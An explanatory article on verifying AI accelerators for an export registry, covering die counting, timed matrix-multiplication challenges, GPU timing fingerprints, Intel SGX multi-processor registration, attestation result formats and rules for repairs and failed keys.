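In stacked accelerators, the number of compute dies that could be missing without a remote check detecting it depends on how the dies are joined. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 MI300Xs has keys only on AID 0. If the dies could be moved freely, all 8,000 compute dies could be missing. If copper bonding keeps each AID 0 attached to its two compute dies, at most 6,000 could be missing.

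### Timing a computation

A compute die without a key can't sign, but the verifier can set a task that takes too long without that die. Some decentralised computing networks, which use GPUs they don't own, already do something similar. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes how such a network sends a task built from a random seed, with a known answer and a deadline, and penalises failure.

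*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes large matrix multiplications as the task. They run on tensor cores, the GPU's circuits for matrix arithmetic, which perform over 90% of the computing in frontier AI work. A registry could use them like this:

1. The verifier sends a fresh seed, which the accelerator expands into two matrices, A and B, each with n rows and n columns.
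2. The accelerator computes the product C = AB and returns a signed hash of C before the deadline.
3. It then sends C itself, which may take much longer.
4. The verifier checks that C matches the hash and is the correct product.

The verifier doesn't have to repeat the multiplication. In Freivalds's method, which the proposal uses, it picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

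A wrong product passes one round with probability at most one half, so it passes 20 rounds less than once in a million attempts. Whole-number arithmetic avoids rounding differences that could make a correct product fail.

Suppose each compute die in the model package performs 1,000 trillion operations a second and n is 100,000. The multiplication takes 2n³ operations, which two compute dies would finish in about one second and one die in about two. Network delay is typically a fraction of a second, so it would not hide the difference. Twenty rounds of checking need about 120n² operations, less than a thousandth of the number needed for the multiplication.

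Measurements on an older GPU show how precisely a local verifier can time such a task. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a checksum program that fills all 108 streaming multiprocessors on NVIDIA's A100. The program took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Adding one useless instruction to its 428-instruction loop raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, above the rejection threshold of 0.4964 seconds. A missing compute die would slow the program far more.

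A limit this tight also fails some unaltered GPUs. Ivanov and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% and repeat the test when a GPU fails. In a fleet of 1,000 packages tested daily, that rate would produce about five false alarms a day, or one every 40 days after a repeat test if failures were independent. But a GPU with poor cooling might fail both times. A registry looking for missing dies could avoid most of these false alarms by setting a looser deadline, such as 1.5 seconds for a one-second task.

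The remaining difficulty is establishing which hardware did the work. SAGE's verifier runs on the same machine as the GPU, whose exact configuration is known, and relies on the attacker having no faster GPU available. An export registry can't rule out a faster GPU. If it tests one package at a time, other accelerators in the data centre could do a missing die's share of the work.

Testing all 1,000 packages at once removes most of that spare capacity, but a loose deadline still leaves some. If packages could share the work perfectly, 2,000 / 1.5, or about 1,333, compute dies could finish the whole fleet's task in 1.5 seconds, so about 667 could be missing without detection. With a deadline of 1.1 seconds, about 182 could be missing. Perfect sharing is unlikely, but the registry still has to choose between a tighter deadline, which causes more false alarms, and a looser one, which can hide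 more missing dies.

Random spot checks would interrupt less work. If 50 of the 1,000 packages lacked a compute die, a random sample of 60 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. But the 940 untested packages could do work for the tested ones, so spot checks are more useful against an owner who can't easily redirect a task.

Even a perfect simultaneous test measures only how much computing hardware responds. An owner could send 1,000 registered compute dies elsewhere, replace them with 1,000 unregistered ones, and still pass. The owner could also forward the seed to hardware at another site and have the hash sent back.

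Timing may also help to identify particular hardware. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a method that needs no key from the GPU's maker. A customer renting a GPU measures the delay between each streaming multiprocessor and each region of memory, then combines this timing fingerprint with measurements of network delay. In a run on a B200, measurements from 169 network probes placed the host within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy locations.

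Replacing a compute die could well change the fingerprint, which would give the verifier some evidence about a die that can't sign. Before using that evidence, a registry would need measurements taken before and after real replacements, as well as data on how much the fingerprint changes with age and repairs.

### How Intel approves a new processor

Owners also change hardware for legitimate reasons, and Intel has a procedure for such changes in servers with several processors. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in protected memory and prove to a remote party that it is doing so. Each processor is a separate package with its own fused keys, but the server has to attest as one machine. The server therefore resembles a package whose dies have separate keys and a shared identity, although replacing a processor in its socket is routine, unlike replacing a die.

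Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, set two requirements that matter here. A processor moved to another server must not continue to use the old server's keys, and a newly added one must pass a check before it receives the existing keys. Intel describes the initial registration as follows:

1. At first boot, the processors generate random platform keys, which they all share.
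2. Each processor encrypts a copy of those keys with its own hardware key. The server's firmware stores the copies in flash memory.
3. The processors produce a manifest that describes all of them, and each one signs it.
4. Intel's registration service checks that every processor is genuine, unrevoked and compatible with the others. It can then issue certificates for the server as a whole.

If someone adds or replaces a processor, the firmware finds no valid copy of the platform keys for it. The firmware then disables SGX and prepares a request, which server software sends to Intel. If Intel approves the processor, its service signs a membership certificate containing the processor's public key. After a restart, the new processor must produce a signature that matches this public key before it receives the platform keys.

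| Change to the server | What happens at the next boot | Does Intel have to approve it? | Identity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes a processor | SGX starts normally | No | The same |
| Someone rearranges the same processors | SGX starts normally | No | The same |
| Someone adds or replaces a processor | SGX stays off until Intel signs a membership certificate | Yes | The same |
| The owner resets SGX to its factory state | The processors generate new platform keys | Yes, before the server can attest | A new one |

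The manufacturer approves a new processor. Intel's interface rejects a request if the service does not recognise the server or the processor, or if the processor is invalid or revoked. The published checks do not cover what happened to the old processor.

Removing a processor needs no approval, which makes sense for Intel's customers. Johnson and colleagues wanted the remaining processors to keep access to the platform keys if one failed, so that a hardware fault would not lock customers out of their data. For a registry, however, removal is the change that matters most. The certificate format that Intel (2020) specifies includes an identifier for the server and a flag for whether more processors can join, but no list of the processors present. In 1,000 two-processor servers, 1,000 processors could be missing and every server would still attest, the same upper limit as for model packages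 in which one compute die signs.

The owner can start a factory reset without permission, and the same processors then return under a new identity. A registry that recorded only certificates would show one server as missing and another as unregistered. Intel's service could link the two identities because it authenticates the individual processors in each manifest.

Some honest owners may choose a reset for practical reasons. Intel warns that its procedure for adding a processor may not suit servers that can't reach the internet, because the reply has to return to the server before SGX will start. A reset also needs registration, but the owner can carry the manifest out through an intermediary.

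### What GPU results report after a change

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, by Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA (2026), proposes a newer format that extends joint attestation to GPUs. It gives one result for a processor, a protected virtual machine and its GPUs. An optional claim records whether all these components are provably bound to one another, as "true", "false" or "unknown".

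The result of a remote check describes the hardware as it was when the verifier collected its evidence. Kostal and colleagues require the system to block later changes, such as the addition of a GPU, because only a full new attestation would reflect them. A registry that checked once a month could learn of a change almost a month late, even if its list of dies were perfect.

The format also treats the GPU as one component. Its sample result for a GB100, a Blackwell GPU, has one unique identifier, attached to the FSP, the security processor that starts early in the boot, and no separate identifier for a second compute die. A sample is weak evidence about the hardware, but a result in this form would not reveal that a die that doesn't sign had been swapped.

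An official investigating an alarm needs more detail than a pass or a fail. The first version of NVIDIA's remote results listed the measurements that failed to match, but the current version reports only whether they matched overall. The draft by Kostal and colleagues separately lists evidence that matched the reference values, evidence that contradicted them and evidence with no reference value. These lists would help the official distinguish a known repair, such as the disabling of memory channels that made some Hopper GPUs fail attestation, from an unexplained change.

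### Allowing for repairs in a die list

A registry could adopt Intel's check on new parts, but it would also have to track removals. Each signed die list could carry a version number. After an approved repair, the maker would sign a new version, withdraw the old one and record whether it had scrapped the removed die, kept it or put it in another package. The list contains only public keys, so the maker would never need a copy of a secret, whereas Intel's registration service receives the platform keys in encrypted form.

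Owners should rarely have a single die replaced because the joints inside a package are hard to undo. More often, an owner would return a faulty package and receive another with different keys. The maker could report the return and the replacement to the registry together, so that officials would not mistake the exchange for a disappearance and an unregistered purchase.

Failed keys are harder to deal with because a die that can't sign may still compute. Suppose each logic die's key has an independent chance p of failing during the accelerator's life. The next table compares three rules for the 1,000 model packages, each with three logic dies. The 0.1% rate is the one assumed earlier for keys in an MI300X, and 2% represents a much less reliable design.

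| Signatures required from each package | Compute dies that could be absent | Honest packages that fail, p = 0.1% | Honest packages that fail, p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2,000 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Any two | 1,000 | Almost none | About 1 |
| All three | 0 | About 3 | About 59 |

At the lower failure rate, the strict rule is clearly better because it closes a gap of 1,000 compute dies while causing about three false alarms over the fleet's life. At a 2% failure rate, 59 legitimate packages would fail the check, and officials would be tempted to accept two signatures. They would do better to keep the strict rule and respond mildly at first by marking the package as incomplete and giving it a timed task.

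A package with a failed key and two working compute dies should finish the task at full speed, while one with a missing compute die would take twice as long. The owner could use other hardware to make up the difference, so the registry should also track how many packages become incomplete. If it expects three over the fleet's life, the chance of ten or more is about 0.1%. A bad batch of keys or a diversion could explain ten, and the maker could check for a bad batch by looking at other customers' packages.

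The strict rule would also raise an alarm if someone swapped two compute dies between registered packages at the same site. Each package would return an unexpected key, but the registry would find that key on the other package's list. It could then confirm that all 2,000 compute dies were still responding from the site and ask the owner for a repair record.
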